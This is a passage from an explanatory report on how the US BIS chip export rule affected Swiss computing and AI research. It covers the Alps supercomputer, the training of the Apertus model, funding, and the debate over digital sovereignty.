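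The control also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, wherever the customer itself is located. For example, a Swiss operator that rents 800 H100s to a German subsidiary of a Chinese group is above the threshold. BIS expects operators to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

The control extends to chips already in Switzerland. If an operator bought H100s for Swiss customers in 2024 and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster adds that this requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. BIS will consider applications case by case. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show customers.

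Research centres may have to check their partnerships too. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule but uses the broader word "entity" when describing the control, and that could include a Chinese university. The threshold is equivalent to about 7% of the chips in Alps, so an ordinary research project is unlikely to reach it.

The rule does not exempt Swiss data centres, so the trade talks between Bern and Washington since late 2025 have not secured an exemption. Switzerland's absence from the list of five countries is not evidence of a concession, since most countries are not on it.

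Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about such earlier arrangements legally contestable and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

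## What the episode meant for Swiss computing and AI research

When BIS published the diffusion rule, Swiss researchers expected trouble with future chip orders. BIS dropped the quota before exporters had to comply, and there is no public evidence that any Swiss buyer delayed, cancelled or brought forward an order because of it. Swiss research does lack computing power, but the main causes seem to be heavy demand and limited public money.

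### Alps and its users

Alps is by far the largest computer in Switzerland. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), part of the federal university ETH Zurich, runs it in Lugano. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess explains in Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer* that the centre can divide the machine into partitions, each with its own software. The weather service MeteoSwiss runs its forecasts on one partition. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a national laboratory, has another for the scientists who use its particle accelerators, and physicists use a third to analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider.

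AI researchers had a much larger share of the Alps supercomputer in 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme of ETH Zurich and its sister institute in Lausanne, EPFL, used it to train a language model named Apertus. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the programme had about 6,000 of the machine's 10,752 main chips during training.

Those chips are Nvidia Grace Hoppers, which combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor of the H100's generation. Together they total about 170 million TPP, a fifth of the Swiss quota, but they arrived too early to count against it. ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024) gives the full number of chips at the inauguration on 14 September 2024, and *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) confirms that Alps reached full capacity that year.

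CSCS also bought chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. That gives it some choice on price and design but no protection against a US export rule, because AMD is also American.

### Why the threat fell on later purchases

Maria Grazia Giuffreda, associate director of CSCS, told Swissinfo in early 2025 that the centre had enough chips for the time being. She was worried about an upgrade she expected between 2028 and 2032, if the restrictions lasted that long. The published quota ended in 2027, so her concern was about what the US government would allow after that.

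A new machine would have been too big for the small-order exception, so CSCS would have had to draw on the shared quota. At the exception's limit of 1,700 H100s a year, CSCS would have needed more than six years to acquire as many chips as Alps has.

EPFL was already estimating how many chips it would need over the next five years, which Marcel Salathé, co-director of its AI Center, called "impossible to plan if you don't even know if your orders will be realised". He also expected demand to grow because of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that got more performance out of each chip. He argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it and use up existing computing capacity sooner.

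ETH Zurich does not seem to have taken a public position on the rule, apart from what Giuffreda said for its supercomputing centre. The closest statement came from Alexander Ilic, head of the ETH AI Center, who estimated in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* in November 2025 that "we" would probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. If he was measuring from Alps, the lower figure is 3.4 billion TPP, more than four times the three-year quota and twice what Bern could have obtained by giving Washington assurances. Ilic was arguing for more spending, not discussing export controls, but by his estimate a lasting quota would have been a serious problem for Swiss research, even though the first three years looked manageable.

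Companies were exposed to the rule sooner than universities. CSCS cannot allow commercial activity on Alps because taxpayers subsidise the system. A company may join a research project there if it covers the costs, but it has to buy or rent chips elsewhere to run its own products. Most companies could have bought what they needed under the small-order exception. The Swiss firms with most to lose were cloud providers that wanted several thousand chips at once to rent out, and any start-ups that depended on them.

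### Apertus and the work already under way

Apertus helps show whether the dispute interrupted research. It is fully open, meaning its developers published the training data pipeline and code as well as the finished model. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages.

According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), the training campaign began in early 2025, around the time BIS published the rule. The main run for the larger version lasted about three months and used 2,048 to 4,096 chips at a time, totalling around 6 million chip-hours. That total would take about 122 days on 2,048 chips or 61 days on 4,096, so the reported length is consistent with a run that had no long stoppage. The team released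 the model on 2 September 2025.

There were plenty of short stoppages, all with technical causes:

- A fault in the Linux operating system, which Nvidia's driver could trigger, frequently crashed parts of the machine.
- A bug in Nvidia's software made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start.
- Other users' work slowed the shared storage, so the team moved the training data to faster disks.

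Coles and colleagues do not mention a chip shortage or any problem with export controls. As the release deadline approached, CSCS temporarily gave the project a larger share of the machine, which it could do because the chips were already in Lugano.

Even an enforced quota would not have stopped this run, since it applied to new shipments. Apertus confirms Giuffreda's view that current work was safe, but it is little evidence of what would have happened to a new purchase. A Swiss institute buying 4,096 H100s for such a project would have needed 65 million TPP, about 8% of the national quota and well over twice the yearly limit for small orders.

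The rule's restriction on training very large closed models would not have blocked Apertus either, because the model is open and its training took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold.

Work on Apertus has continued on the same computer. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. In his May slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Salathé (2026) had given June as the date and said he expected version 2 in the winter of 2026/27. He called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but said it could not compare with commercial models, for resource and legal reasons.

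### What Swiss operators have bought since

CSCS does not appear to have bought a large number of AI chips since the rule. Data Center Dynamics gave the speed of Alps as 434.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) when it ranked seventh in the world. Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) gives the same speed in November 2026, when Alps ranked tenth. This figure comes from a benchmark that CSCS need not repeat, so it might not reflect a small addition. But CSCS's headlines from August 2025 to November 2026 do not mention a new AI machine either.

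This is what one would expect without any US rule. Alps was only a few months old in January 2025, and CSCS was not planning to upgrade it for at least three years. Supercomputers normally slip down the ranking as newer ones open.

The centre's most prominent new machine will be an IBM quantum computer. Netzwoche's *ETH Zürich hostet neuen IBM-Quantencomputer* (2026) describes it as one of the company's most advanced. It will not reduce demand for AI chips, and IBM is another American supplier.

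*KI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (Netzwoche, 2026) reported that an AI supercomputer went into operation in Arlesheim, near Basel, in June 2026. Its private operator, Phoeniqs, developed it with Nvidia, IBM and Dell and rents it to companies and institutions, according to All About Industries. Cloud providers like Phoeniqs were the kind of business most exposed to the rule, but there is no sign that it affected the supercomputer's timing. There is also no documented change to an order by Swisscom, the national telecoms company.

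Swissinfo wrote in November 2025 that the American restrictions had "dealt a blow" to Swiss AI research and development. The article names no project that lost chips, and BIS had stopped applying the rule six months earlier, so the phrase describes what people had feared better than what happened.

Some harm could have gone unrecorded, because companies seldom publish their chip orders, and one that postponed a decision in the spring of 2025 would have had little reason to announce it. Salathé's problem with planning was real for about four months, whether or not anyone changed an order, but the public evidence doesn't show how much harm it did.

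### Money and the next machine

Alps is full. Schulthess told Netzwoche in *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a new supercomputer normally reaches full use only midway through its life, but that Alps had practically no idle time from the start. He attributed this to the AI boom and especially Apertus. Researchers who want more computing time are therefore competing for a machine that has not grown since 2024.

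Public spending has been modest. Swissinfo puts it at around 100 million francs for Alps and another 20 million through 2028 for the Swiss AI Initiative, plus about 10 million a year for management and energy. Singapore, which was also in Tier 2, has set aside the equivalent of 1.3 billion francs for AI projects. Salathé wants much larger investments and argues that public money would attract private money. He complained that the government was instead cutting research and innovation budgets in its savings package.

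At the price Harithas used, filling the quota with H100s would have cost about ten times what Switzerland spent on Alps. Public researchers would have run out of money long before they used up the quota by themselves. The risk for them was that companies with more money would use it up first.

CSCS has not announced a successor to Alps. It has planned an extension to EPFL's data centre in Lausanne, which Data Center Dynamics describes mainly as a way to make services more reliable. MeteoSwiss forecasts, for example, depended entirely on the site in Lugano. A second location protects against a local failure but does not by itself add much computing power.

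Schulthess has suggested putting the larger machines abroad. In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, he said Switzerland would never have data centres of several hundred megawatts like those of Microsoft or Google. He recommended Finland, Norway and Sweden, which have hydroelectric power far from cities, and said Switzerland should use its own sites for innovative pilot projects. His model was Lumi, a supercomputer that ten countries, including Switzerland, set up in a former paper factory in Finland.

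All three Nordic countries were exempt from the quota, but the rule's headquarters test would still have applied to chips that a Swiss institution bought for a site in one of them. Using time on a Finnish institution's computer would have been easier.

Politics also complicates shared European computing. Schulthess complained that Switzerland could no longer participate fully in Lumi's EU-controlled umbrella organisation after breaking off talks with the EU on a framework agreement. He seems to have said this before the chip rule, and Switzerland's position may have changed since. Meanwhile, the EU's programme is growing, and EuroHPC JU expects its second exascale computer, Alice Recoque, in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). An exascale machine reaches at least 1,000 petaflops, more than twice the speed of Alps.

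### The argument about dependence

Even before the rule, CSCS had promoted Alps as protecting Switzerland's "digital sovereignty". In 2025 this became a wider public argument, and the chips were one of several reasons. Swissinfo also cites an outage of Amazon's cloud services in October and the army chief's criticism of the army's use of Microsoft software. The government adopted a report on digital sovereignty on 26 November 2025, according to ti&m's *Digital sovereignty has become a marketing concept*. The following September, *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* (Ibrahim, 2026) linked digital dependence to a national vote on neutrality.

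Supporters of more domestic capacity want control over data and over who can switch a service off. Phoeniqs markets its Arlesheim computer as a way for customers to keep their data in Switzerland instead of using foreign cloud companies. A Swissinfo article estimates that countries like Switzerland each send tens of billions a year to the United States for software licences and cloud storage, and suggests investing that money at home. This economic argument is weaker for AI computers than for software, because a Swiss operator has to pay much of the price of a new machine to Nvidia or AMD.

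A Swiss data centre would still run on American chips. Salathé, who wants more spending, accepts this objection and told Swissinfo that control over the whole supply chain was "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Schulthess thinks Switzerland can have digital sovereignty but not digital autonomy.

The Apertus team could keep working whatever Washington decided about new exports, because its chips were already in Lugano. Having them there is an advantage over waiting for an order, and it lasts for several years. But the team still needed American help after delivery. Engineers from Nvidia and from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built Alps, co-wrote the paper by Coles and colleagues, and some faults disappeared only when Nvidia issued a new driver. CSCS wrote temporary fixes for several faults itself, so local expertise reduced the dependence on American help but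 did not end it.

The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the Swiss government's work, is cautious for a different reason. A spokesperson told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on infrastructure and staff, and doubted whether this was sustainable. The doubt is reasonable, since Switzerland is cutting research budgets. The Chancellery also argued that open-source models like Apertus offer no extra stability because volunteers around the world maintain them. This describes Apertus poorly, since Swisscom (2025) reports that a team of engineers and researchers from CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL will update it regularly. The team has already released a second version.

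In his slides, Salathé rated access to advanced computing at 100 for the United States, 75 for China, 50 for Switzerland and 45 for the EU and the United Kingdom together. He forecast that the combined EU and UK score would rise to 55 while Switzerland's stayed at 50. These scores are his judgements, not measurements, but they fit the contrast between Europe's new supercomputers and Switzerland's unchanged Alps system. He gave Switzerland the highest score for talent.

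Some researchers want smaller countries to pool their resources. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London have proposed a federation of national AI systems that would share data, infrastructure and research, and another group wants an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. Pooling could help Switzerland pay for its next machine, but it would still depend on US suppliers unless the partners also learned to make competitive chips. Lumi, for example, uses the same AMD chips as one part of Alps.
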